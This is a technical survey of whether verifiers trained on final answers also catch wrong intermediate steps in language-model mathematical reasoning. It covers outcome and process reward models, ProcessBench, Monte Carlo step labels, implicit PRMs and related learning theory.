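# Does a verifier that is good at judging final answers also check intermediate reasoning steps?

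## Judging an answer and checking a step

A large language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working, called its chain of reasoning or chain of thought, before it gives a result. The chain divides into steps, often one line or paragraph each, and ends in a final answer such as a number. A verifier is a model that judges whether all or part of a solution is correct. When the right final answer is already known, a short program can compare the model's answer with it. Steps have no such answer key, so a person or a model has to read each one and judge its step validity, meaning whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Developers can therefore train verifiers on many final answers with little effort, so it matters a good deal whether a verifier that judges answers well can also find a wrong step.

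Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for trained answer verifiers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The OpenAI group built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem from one model, labelled each correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time the second model ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one. The gain was about as large as that from a thirtyfold increase in model size. The group noted that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and that its labels count these as correct.

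At test time they used best-of-N selection, which means sampling N solutions, keeping the one the verifier scores highest, and grading its final answer. Verifiers have two other main uses. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's score is the reward for the model writing the solutions. In monitoring, one model reads another's chain of reasoning and flags what looks wrong. Overlooking bad steps does no harm in best-of-N selection as long as the final answer is right, but in training it rewards bad reasoning, and in monitoring it misses the errors the verifier is there to find.

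### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in what goes in, what the training labels record and what comes out.

| Verifier | Input | Training label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | Problem and solution | Final-answer label: does the final answer match the reference? | A score for the whole solution |
| Process reward model (PRM) | Problem and the steps so far | Usually a step label: is this step correct? | A score for each step |
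| Generative verifier | Problem and solution, with an instruction to check | Either kind of label, often with written checks to imitate | A written check, then a verdict |

The first two differ less in how they work than the table suggests. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to predict correctness after every token (a word or piece of a word), always with the same target, and found that this eventually beat a single prediction at the end. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their ORM the same way and used its prediction at the last token as the score. An ORM of this type therefore also produces numbers partway through a solution, which can be read as step scores but may not be valid ones. For their PRM, Lightman and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions.

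Unlike the other two kinds of verifier, a generative verifier writes out its judgement as text, and it can be trained either to judge final answers or to check steps. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model to write a step-by-step check of a solution and then answer Yes or No to whether the final answer is correct. The score is the probability of Yes, averaged over 32 sampled checks. For the grade-school problems, another model wrote the training checks with access to a reference solution, and the researchers kept the checks whose final verdict was right. Nobody graded the remarks about individual steps. In one example, a solution overlooks the word "each" and prices two streaming services at $8 instead of $16. A conventional scoring verifier gave it 0.999, while the generative one found the faulty step and gave 0.0015. The final answer was also wrong,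 so the example can't distinguish skill at checking steps from skill at judging answers. Other generative verifiers give a verdict on every step. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one that writes a rationale before each step's verdict and ends with a Yes or No for the whole solution.

The name PRM can also mislead. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some of the literature uses it for models that estimate the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. The prefix value is this probability for a given model continuing from the steps so far. It is popular because estimating it requires no human readers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried a version in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* in which a model continues eight times from each step, and the step counts as correct if any continuation ends in the right answer. This kind of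 label, called a Monte Carlo step label, can be wrong in either direction, because a model may recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one.

### The face-mask problem

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print a small example that shows the difference. Tyrion changes his mask twice on every outing and makes three outings a day, and the problem asks how many masks he gets through in two days. The model's solution has three lines:

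1. Tyrion goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so that makes 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks" daily, and a day contains 2 days, which gives 6 × 2 = 12 masks for 2 days.
3. The final answer is 12.

The final answer, 12, matches the reference, so an answer checker passes the solution. If the solution were in an ORM's training set, the label "correct" would apply to all of it, including the claim that a day contains two days. A step checker accepts the first line and rejects the second. Uesato and colleagues say a solution has a trace error when its final answer is right but at least one step is wrong.

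The second line counts as a major mistake under the instructions given to the study's human annotators, because the information in it is incorrect. The instructions also counted a step as a major mistake if the correct solution could not be reached without undoing it. The multiplication is the one the problem calls for, so a charitable reader could treat the line as only badly worded, but it still meets the first criterion. The example is "lemon-picked", by the paper's own description, and it comes from a model that had been rewarded only for final answers.

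A Monte Carlo step label would very probably miss the error. The number 12 already appears by the end of line 2, and almost any continuation will copy it as the final answer, so the prefix value is close to 1 even though the step is invalid.

Best-of-N selection needs one number per solution, so the user of a PRM has to combine the step scores. Suppose a PRM gives three lines the scores 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90 (invented figures). The product is 0.044 and the minimum is 0.05, so both would rank the solution low, but the last step's score alone, 0.90, would rank it high. Lightman and colleagues use the product, which is the probability that every step is correct if the step scores are treated as independent. The product penalises length, since ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60 and twenty to 0.36, even though the weakest step is equally good in both. Choosing the product over the minimum made little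 difference to their results. When their PRM selected from 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

For a PRM trained on Monte Carlo step labels, it matters how the step scores are combined. Each score already predicts whether the final answer will be correct, so multiplying them counts much the same prediction repeatedly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last step's score works best for these models, while the product and the minimum work better for models trained on human or model judgements of each step. They add that using the last step's score departs from a PRM's intended purpose.

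### The first-error task

Most recent work measures step checking directly with the first-error task, in which a verifier names the earliest wrong step in a solution or reports that there is none. The standard version is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the Qwen team at Alibaba. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open-source models. Of these, 400 are to problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each are to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, three harder sets that run up to olympiad level. Because models break their working into paragraphs in different ways, another model re-divided every solution into steps of comparable size. The verifier returns the index of the first wrong step, counting from zero, or −1 if all steps are correct. The face-mask solution would be labelled 1.

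Half of the solutions in each set have a correct final answer and half have an incorrect one. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first error, which could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more, one at a time, until three gave the same result. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached this agreement, so the benchmark probably favours errors that experts can agree on. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on fewer than half. The annotators could also see the reference solutions, because they hesitated too much without them. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answers but not the reference solutions, to avoid biasing them towards one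 method.

The annotators ended with 2,221 flawed solutions and 1,179 sound ones, the imbalance being due to right answers with a wrong step somewhere above them. ProcessBench scores a verifier on the two groups separately. On a flawed solution it earns credit only for the exact step. On a sound one it has to return −1. The headline figure is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

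where *a* is the accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* the accuracy on sound ones. (This is not the more familiar F1 of precision and recall.) The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which is the reason for using it. A verifier that approves everything has *a* = 0 and *b* = 100 and scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 50. One small Qwen mathematics model came near to doing this on the GSM8K problems: it passed every sound solution, found 15.5% of the errors, and scored 26.8.

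The metric is still used, but scores are comparable only if the verifiers were given the same information. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 located 85 of 100 errors exactly and passed 97 of 100 sound solutions, for an F1 of 90.6. It was given the reference derivation and the answer, and the problems came from the two easier sets. A PRM needs a score cut-off before it can be tested this way. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error.

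Labelling stops at the first error partly because readers can reasonably disagree about whether the steps after it are correct. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a step finds *x* = 2 when *x* is 3, and the algebra after it may be flawless and still produce only wrong numbers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this disagreement by labelling prefixes, meaning the problem plus all steps up to a given point. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too. Lightman and colleagues also had a practical reason to stop at the first error. A reader without an answer key must look for a mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, and can stop at the first one, so labelling up to that point takes little more work than judging the whole solution.

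The convention works less well when models correct their own mistakes, as they now often do in long chains of reasoning. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a step after a mistake incorrect if it builds on the mistake and correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach. *OPV* (2025) instructs its verifier to count even the faulty step as correct if a later step properly revises it. A solution with a corrected mistake can therefore count as flawed under ProcessBench's rule but sound under *OPV*'s.

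### Three meanings of the question

The question "Does a verifier that judges final answers well also check intermediate steps?" can mean at least three things. The studies do not all address the same one, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

One version of this question is whether a verifier trained only on final-answer labels gives lower scores where the reasoning goes wrong. Uesato and colleagues reported an early and rather surprising sign that it does. On GSM8K, their ORM agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer, and they warned against generalising because a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer in school arithmetic.

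Whatever verifiers are trained on, there is also a measurement question of whether one that ranks solutions better than another also finds errors better. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained verifiers on Monte Carlo, model-written and human step labels. The verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels was best at choosing among eight solutions, followed by those trained on model-written and then human labels. The order was reversed on ProcessBench, which tests step checking. The best-of-eight results were within about one percentage point of each other, so the reversal may be partly noise. But the ProcessBench results were far apart, so the best-of-eight scores barely reflected a large difference in step checking.

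Finally, the question can be whether a model that is able to check steps still does so once it sees that the answer is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models check 237 solutions to hard physics questions for errors, with and without the correct answer supplied. Having the answer helped the models flag many more of the solutions that reached a wrong answer, but there was no evidence that it helped with the 24 that reached the right answer and contained an error. The group also scored a rule that ignores the reasoning and flags a solution only when its final answer disagrees with the reference. This rule flagged none of the 24, yet its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed) was 0.888, higher than the models' average even when they had the answer.

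## Theory: what final-answer labels can teach about steps

The predictions of Uesato and colleagues' ORM matched human step labels more often than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on, so a verifier can evidently learn something about steps from final answers. In theory, it learns the prefix value, which matches step validity only under conditions that written reasoning often doesn't meet.

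### Prefix value and step validity

An ORM like that of Cobbe and colleagues has the same target, the final-answer label, after every token. Take a prefix *s*, and suppose that a share *q* of the training solutions beginning with *s* end in the right answer. If the verifier outputs *v* at that point, its average cross-entropy loss on those solutions is

$$-q\log v-(1-q)\log(1-v),$$

which is smallest at *v* = *q*. Squared error has its minimum in the same place. Long prefixes hardly ever recur in a training set, so in practice the verifier has to generalise from similar ones, but the quantity it approximates is

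$$V(s)=P(\text{right final answer}\mid s,\ \text{continuing model}),$$

where the continuing model is the one that wrote the training solutions. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, defines the same quantity and keeps it apart from a second set of variables, which record whether each step is valid. A learner that sees only final answers gets evidence about those variables indirectly, through the outcomes that valid and invalid steps tend to lead to. V also changes with the continuing model. A stronger model will finish more solutions from the same prefix, although the mathematics on the page is no more or less valid than before.

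For V to serve as a test of validity, the model must reliably reach the right answer from a sound prefix and never reach it from a flawed one, either by repairing the error or by making a second error that cancels it. V then stays near 1 until the first wrong step, where it drops to 0. If we only need a cut-off that separates sound prefixes from flawed ones, it is enough for every sound prefix to have a higher V than every flawed one.

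School arithmetic comes fairly close to this, since a wrong step there seldom leads to a right answer. Longer problems don't, even if no errors are repaired. Emadi models tasks that succeed only if every step is valid, and gives the example of a 100-step process with 99% accuracy per step. The chance that all the steps are correct is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Similarly, a flawless prefix with 69 steps left has a V just under 0.5, so a verifier with its cut-off at 0.5 would reject it. Repair can cause the opposite mistake, accepting a flawed prefix, because it gives such prefixes a high V. So can an error that no later step depends on, such as the claim in the face-mask solution that a day contains two days.

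### A sound prefix and a flawed one

Suppose a model continues two prefixes from the same problem eight times each (the numbers are invented). Prefix A is sound but uses a method that needs a long calculation, and 3 continuations reach the right answer. Prefix B is missing a minus sign, but the model usually notices the error when it checks its result, and 6 continuations reach the right answer. A Monte Carlo step label depends only on these counts and on how many successes the developer requires.

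| Continuations that must succeed for "correct" | Prefix A (sound, 3 of 8) | Prefix B (flawed, 6 of 8) | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1, 2 or 3 | Correct | Correct | 1 |
| At least 4, 5 or 6 | Incorrect | Correct | 2 |
| At least 7, or all 8 | Incorrect | Incorrect | 1 |

No threshold labels both prefixes correctly, because the sound one, A, has the lower count. A majority rule gets both wrong. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "hard estimate" for the rule that accepts any single success and "soft estimate" for the share of successes used directly as the label. The soft estimate needs no threshold, but it still gives B a higher label (0.75) than A (0.375).

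Sampling more continuations does not help, and under the any-success rule it can make the labels less accurate. A flawed prefix from which the model recovers 5% of the time gets the label "correct" with probability 0.34 if there are eight continuations and 0.99 if there are a hundred. With eight, a sound prefix that the model completes 5% of the time gets the label "incorrect" with probability 0.66. Yuan and colleagues describe the hard estimate as too high and the soft one as too low, since a weak model fails on difficult problems even from a good start. But the soft estimate, the share of successes, is an unbiased estimate of that model's own prefix value. It is too low only compared with what a better model could do from the same point. Labeling also takes a lot of computation, since eight continuations from each of ten steps add 80 solutions to generate.

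### How far back an outcome reaches

An ORM does without these continuations and has to work from one outcome per solution. Emadi asks how much such outcomes can reveal about an early step. Imagine two versions of a process that differ only in whether step *t* is valid, with *H* − *t* steps still to come. Let Δ² measure how easily an observer could tell the two versions apart right after the step (it is a chi-squared divergence, which is 0 when they look identical). Each later step blurs the difference, because good and bad states can lead to the same next state. If at most a fraction η of the divergence survives each step, the number of outcomes needed to tell the versions apart satisfies

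$$n\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2},$$

where ε is the sum of the two error rates the observer will tolerate. The requirement grows exponentially with the distance to the end. When Δ² is 0.1, a million outcomes can inform the observer about steps up to roughly 110 from the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7.

Repair is one cause of blurring. If a sound prefix goes wrong 1% of the time at each step and the chain never recovers, the paper's formula for overlapping states gives an η of at most 0.99, and with the same million outcomes the limit moves beyond 1,100 steps. So outcomes are most informative about early steps in tasks where V and validity already agree best about errors, and least informative in tasks where models often correct themselves.

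However, the bound applies to an observer who sees only the outcomes. A verifier also reads the steps and has knowledge from pretraining, so it doesn't need a million outcomes to learn how many hours there are in a day. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that their ORM did better on steps than on answers because a step that looks wrong is a clue to a wrong answer. The theory describes a perfect fit to final-answer labels, and an imperfect fit could be closer to step validity, but that has to be tested by experiment.

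### Step scores from an answer-trained model

An ORM that scores only whole solutions can also yield step scores if its score has a particular form. Yuan and colleagues start with a language model, the reference model, and train a copy of it. The score of a solution *y* is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, where β is a positive constant (0.05 in their experiments). Training, which uses final-answer labels but no step labels, raises the scores of solutions with right answers and lowers the others.

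A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the earlier ones. The logarithm turns the product into a sum over the *T* tokens:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}.$$

The subscript θ marks the trained model. If the trained model gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, that token adds 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035, to the score. A step's score is the sum of these terms over its tokens, and Yuan and colleagues call a model used this way an implicit PRM.

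They also prove what the running total means. Write *q*ₜ for the sum up to token *t*. Then

$$q_t=\beta\log\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\ \middle|\ y_{\le t}\right],$$

where the expectation is over the ways the reference model might finish the solution. The quantity inside the brackets is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole solution. It factors into a ratio for the prefix, which is fixed, and a ratio for the remainder *z*. Averaging the second ratio over the reference model's continuations gives

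$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid y_{\le t})}=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid y_{\le t})=1.$$

Only the prefix ratio is left, and β times its logarithm is *q*ₜ. The running total is therefore a kind of average, weighted towards high scores, of the final scores that the reference model's continuations would receive. Computing it doesn't require sampling those continuations.

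The proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one, so the identity would also hold for a model trained on shuffled labels. That model's running totals would accurately predict its final scores, even though those scores would be useless for judging correctness. The step scores can carry information about correctness only if the whole-solution score does.

Suppose it does, and perfectly: every solution to a problem scores *a* if its answer is right and −*b* if it is wrong. Substituting these into the identity gives

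$$q_t=\beta\log\!\left[V e^{a/\beta}+(1-V)\,e^{-b/\beta}\right],$$

where *V* is the prefix value with the reference model continuing. For a given problem, this rises with *V* and depends on nothing else in the prefix. So even a flawless implicit PRM recovers the prefix value on a stretched scale. In the earlier example, let half of the reference model's solutions be right, and let the two exponential terms be 1.9 and 0.1 (their average over its solutions must equal 1). The sound prefix A then gets 0.05 × ln 0.775, about −0.013, and the flawed prefix B gets 0.05 × ln 1.45, about +0.019.

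Yuan and colleagues also prove that *q*ₜ lies between the mean and the maximum of the learned score over possible continuations. They suggest that it could therefore be more accurate than a soft or hard Monte Carlo estimate. Even if it is, it still estimates prefix value, as those two do. The method has done well at best-of-N selection, for which prefix value is well suited.

### When total rewards are enough

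A more general argument for doing without step labels comes from reinforcement learning theory. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a process of *H* steps in which each step earns a reward, and a dataset that records only the total for each run. Their method fits a step-reward function by least squares, so that its sums match the recorded totals, and passes it to any algorithm that expects step rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing the next step, and its value *J* is the total reward it earns on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value computed from the fitted rewards satisfies, up to a constant factor,

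$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}.$$

The dataset contains |𝒟| runs of the policy π_off, and |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. *C* is the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the policy π visits any state-action pair more often than π_off does. The error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many runs to keep the same error. The theorem mainly shows that total rewards are worse than step rewards by at most polynomial factors like this one.

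The result is surprising because the obvious argument compares whole runs, which gives a far larger coefficient. In a process with 20 two-way choices, for example, the state might record only how many choices have been made, and the data might come from coin flips. If the policy we want to evaluate always goes left, it makes each left choice twice as often as that choice appears in the data, so *C* is 2. But it produces the all-left run 2²⁰ times as often, or about a million times. Jia and colleagues avoid the larger number by using the fact that many runs pass through the same state. If the fitted rewards were badly wrong before or after a state that appears often in the data, some of the total rewards for runs through that state would be wrong too.

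Text doesn't have this structure when the state is everything written so far. Two solutions that differ in their first word never share a state after that, so the coefficient in the example goes back up to a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses the same log-ratio as the implicit PRM, when it treats each token as an action. Emadi likewise places long reasoning chains outside the theorem's favourable regime, because coverage worsens exponentially with length.

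The assumption that the recorded total equals the sum of the true step rewards is more serious for verifiers. Suppose each valid step in an n-step solution earns 1/n and each invalid step earns 0. The three-line face-mask solution then earns 2/3, but its final-answer label is 1. A 100-step solution with one fatal error earns 0.99, but its label is 0. One can satisfy the assumption by setting every true step reward to 0 except the last, which is 1 if the answer is right. The theorem then applies, but the "true step rewards" no longer indicate which steps are valid.

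Even when the sum is right, the theorem does not show which steps are wrong, because it bounds the value of a policy, which is an average of totals. Jia and colleagues note that errors on individual steps can be large and still cancel in the sum. Suppose each of two steps earns half a point if it is valid. A fitted function could give the half point to a flawed first step and then subtract half a point from the next step's score. Every total and every policy's value would still be correct, so no amount of data on totals could reveal that the function had penalized the wrong step.

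In some problems, totals are much less informative than step rewards even for choosing a policy. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studied learners that gather their own data, and again found the two kinds of feedback nearly equivalent when a related measure of coverage is bounded. But it also constructed a family of two-step problems whose rewards depend on *d* unknown parameters. In these problems, the number of attempts needed grows as *d*² for a learner with step rewards but exponentially in *d* for a learner with totals. Chain length can't explain this difference, because the chains have only two steps.

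#### Values and changes in value

Developers who use prefix values as rewards can use either the value after a step (a Q-function in reinforcement learning) or the change in value across it (an advantage function). Jia and colleagues prove that replacing the true reward with the advantage function of any policy preserves the best policy, and that replacing it with a Q-function may not.

Their counterexample has two moves. The first leads to room *b* or room *c* and earns nothing. The second earns 1 or 0 in *b* and 2/3 or 1/2 in *c*, so the best plan is to go to *b* and earn 1. Under a poor policy that takes the worse option in either room, going to *b* has a Q-value of 0 and going to *c* has a Q-value of 1/2. Adding the Q-values along each route gives at most 0 + 1 = 1 through *b* and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 through *c*, so a policy trained on those sums goes to *c* and earns 2/3. The sums count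 the reward expected in *c* twice, once on arrival and again when the policy earns it. Advantages subtract the reward already expected, so the best route through *c* totals 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and the best route through *b* totals 1.

This is a good reason to prefer changes in prefix value as training rewards, but it doesn't make them measures of validity. Suppose a model is at a point where it writes prefix A or prefix B with equal probability. The value at that point is the average of 3/8 and 6/8, or 9/16, so the sound step has an advantage of −3/16 and the flawed step has an advantage of +3/16. The theorem still holds, because a policy rewarded only for correct final answers should choose the repairable error over the hard calculation.

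### Learning from the first error

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) defines verification in terms of step validity. The verifier receives a problem and a partial solution, and outputs yes if the last step is a legitimate inference from what comes before. In the first-error task, it checks longer and longer partial solutions and reports the first step that gets a no. The training data are random solutions labelled with the location of the first error, if there is one.

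Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class *H* of candidate verifiers that includes a perfect one (*H* is no longer the number of steps). It suffices to have

$$m=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\log|H|+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

labelled solutions and to pick any candidate that makes no mistake on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, that candidate errs on at most a share ε of new solutions from the same source. The proof is short. A candidate with an error rate above ε survives *m* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, and there are at most |*H*| such candidates to rule out. With about a million candidates (2²⁰) and both ε and δ at 0.01, the formula asks for roughly 1,850 solutions, and each doubling of the class adds about 70 more.

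With only final-answer labels, this argument fails at its first step. Suppose a learner assumes that a solution with a right answer has no wrong steps. The face-mask solution has a right answer, so when the perfect verifier rejects its second line, the learner counts that as a mistake. It would then discard the perfect verifier, the one it is looking for, and might keep a verifier that approves every solution with a right answer.

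The bound shows which labels are sufficient, but its numbers are of little practical use for large models. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power 16 billion settings, so at ε = 0.01 the formula requires over a trillion labelled solutions, whereas Lightman and colleagues trained a useful PRM on 75,000.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) claims that final-answer labels require more examples than step labels by a factor of the order of *n*/ln *n* for chains of *n* steps, or about 6.7 at 20 steps. The two bounds given in support don't imply this factor. According to them, after *T* examples the error is at most a constant times *n* ln(*T*/*n*)/*T* with step labels, and at least the same constant times *n* ln(*T*)/*T* with final-answer labels. The ratio of the two bounds is ln *T*/ln(*T*/*n*), which is only 1.35 for 20 steps and 100,000 examples. The theorem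 also concerns a verifier that predicts whether a chain reaches the right answer, so it wouldn't settle how well either kind of label teaches a model to find errors.

#### Verifiers for unfamiliar solutions

The guarantee of Balcan and colleagues covers only solutions drawn from the training source, and a model that rewrites its work after a rejection no longer produces those. They therefore define a stronger goal, the trustable verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty solution, whatever its source. To learn such a verifier, the learner receives every correct solution from a trusted reasoner for each training problem and creates negative examples by departing from those solutions at each possible step. This requires a finite set of possible steps and a small number of correct solutions. Under those conditions the same formula holds, with *m* now counting problems. However, the verifier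 rejects valid solutions that the trusted reasoner would not have given.

If the learner sees only one random correct solution per problem, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to |*H*| itself in the worst case. With a million candidates, the relevant term rises from about 14 to about a million. This happens because the learner must accept only what every surviving candidate accepts, and removing the candidates that are too strict takes many examples.

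*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed source. Solutions arrive one at a time in any order and may depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. After each verdict, the learner finds out where the first error was. The paper counts soundness mistakes (accepting a wrong step) separately from completeness mistakes (rejecting a correct one). It characterises exactly the smallest total number of mistakes a learner can guarantee for a given limit on soundness mistakes.

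Allowing the learner to accept even one wrong step can greatly reduce its total number of mistakes. Suppose a solver uses 1,000 rules of inference and exactly one is invalid, but the learner doesn't know which. If the learner may never accept a wrong step, it has to reject each rule the first time it appears, and it could reject 999 good ones before it is sure. If it may accept one wrong step, it can approve everything until the bad rule is used, and make only one mistake in all.

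Recorded examples can't always replace this interaction. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which the verifier wrongly rejects a good step, and the model then produces a kind of solution that hardly ever appears in recordings of an expert verifier, so the learner has had almost no chance to see the error it contains. For the same number of examples, learning from recordings can raise the rate of soundness mistakes by a factor proportional to the VC dimension of the class (the largest number of inputs on which its members can produce every possible pattern of verdicts). The feedback in the interactive version is still the position of the first wrong step. A small, complete set of correct solutions for each problem can replace the expert who supplies this feedback, but a list of final answers can't.

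## The first training comparisons, 2022 and 2023

The first two studies to test the effect of final-answer labels experimentally seem at first to disagree. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that an ORM did nearly as well as a PRM, but a year later Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that a PRM did much better. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and later experiments have tested their conclusions more directly. They are still worth reading closely because most of those experiments start from claims in one of these two papers.

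### Grade-school problems and a 70B model

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained one version of the model to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions and gave another only five worked examples in its prompt. For each system, they reported final-answer error (the share of problems with a wrong answer) and the rate of trace errors among solutions with right answers. To estimate the trace error rate, people read 200 right-answer solutions per system, with two readers per solution.

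The group trained the ORM on about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each of about 7,100 training problems. For step labels, annotators marked the first major mistake in only 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps. Because there were so few, the group started the PRM from the finished ORM and trained it further on these steps. Comparing the two therefore shows what the step labels contributed.

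At test time, each system sampled 96 solutions per problem. Without a verifier, it returned a random solution from those with the most common answer. With a verifier, it weighted each solution's vote by the verifier's score and returned the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. The group calls this reranking.

| Model writing the solutions | Selection | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%), with range |
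|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitates human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitates human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Five examples, then trained on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Five examples, then trained on final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples, then trained against an ORM | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
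| Imitates human solutions, then trained on final answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |

A solution counts toward the lower end of each range only if both readers judged it flawed, and toward the upper end if either did. The ranges are wide because the readers often disagreed about which solutions were flawed. They gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most solutions were sound. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The difference between the ORM's 4.4% and the PRM's 3.5% amounts to about two solutions in 200, so we can conclude very little from it.

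The fall from 11.4% to 4.4% is more reliable because it appears whichever way one counts, and it is good evidence that the ORM's scores depend on the reasoning. Trace error covers only solutions with right answers, so a verifier can't reduce it just by picking right answers more often. Among solutions that ended in the same number, the ORM must have tended to give higher scores to those with sound steps. Still, picking one sound solution out of dozens is easier than finding an error. It only requires flawed solutions to score a little lower on average, perhaps just because they are clumsily written.

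The group also used these signals to train the model that writes the solutions. In each round, the model sampled solutions and learned to imitate the ones the group kept. One variant kept solutions with correct final answers, and another kept the solution with the highest ORM score among 96 samples. For the model that began with five examples, trace error was 12.4% after training on final answers, even after reranking, and 5.5% after training against an ORM. Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires either step feedback or a reward model that emulates it.

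That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, one variant kept every solution with a right answer while the other kept only the best of 96, so some of the improvement may come from stricter selection rather than from what was selected for. Second, the paper's summary gives 12.4% as the best trace error of any model trained directly on final answers, but its results include one with 3.7%. That model had first been trained to imitate human solutions, which the researchers count as a kind of step supervision. The high trace errors therefore came from models trained on almost no human reasoning for these problems, and final-answer training did not obviously worsen the reasoning of a model that had already learned from human solutions.

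### Testing the 85% figure

Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) agreed with step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels 77% of the time, on 162 validation solutions with 913 steps. However, because of how the two labels work, even some verifiers that check nothing would agree more often with the step labels.

If a six-step solution is sound until an error in step 5 ruins the answer, its final-answer label marks all six steps incorrect, while its step labels mark the first four correct and the last two incorrect. This is because the study counted every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. A verifier that approved every step regardless of content would match four of the step labels and none of the final-answer labels. When a real ORM scores step 2, its input includes only the text so far, not the error in step 5. If the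 start looks promising, the ORM will predict success, which matches the step label rather than the final-answer label.

A little algebra shows how much depends on such cases. Treat each prediction as a plain yes or no, and let *d* be the share of steps on which the two labels differ. Where the labels coincide, a prediction matches both or neither, so those steps contribute nothing to the gap. If the ORM sides with the step label on a share *p* of the others, then

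$$0.85-0.77=d\,p-d\,(1-p)=d\,(2p-1).$$

Across 913 steps, the ORM agreed with the step label about 73 more times than with the final-answer label. This gap can only come from steps where the two labels differ, so the share of such steps, *d*, is at least 0.08. The two agreement rates add up to 1.62, which is the average number of labels the ORM agreed with per step. That number is at most 2 when the labels are the same and exactly 1 when they differ, so 1.62 ≤ 2(1 − *d*) + *d*, and *d* is at most 0.38. The ORM therefore agreed with the step label on anywhere from about 60% to all of the steps where the labels differ.

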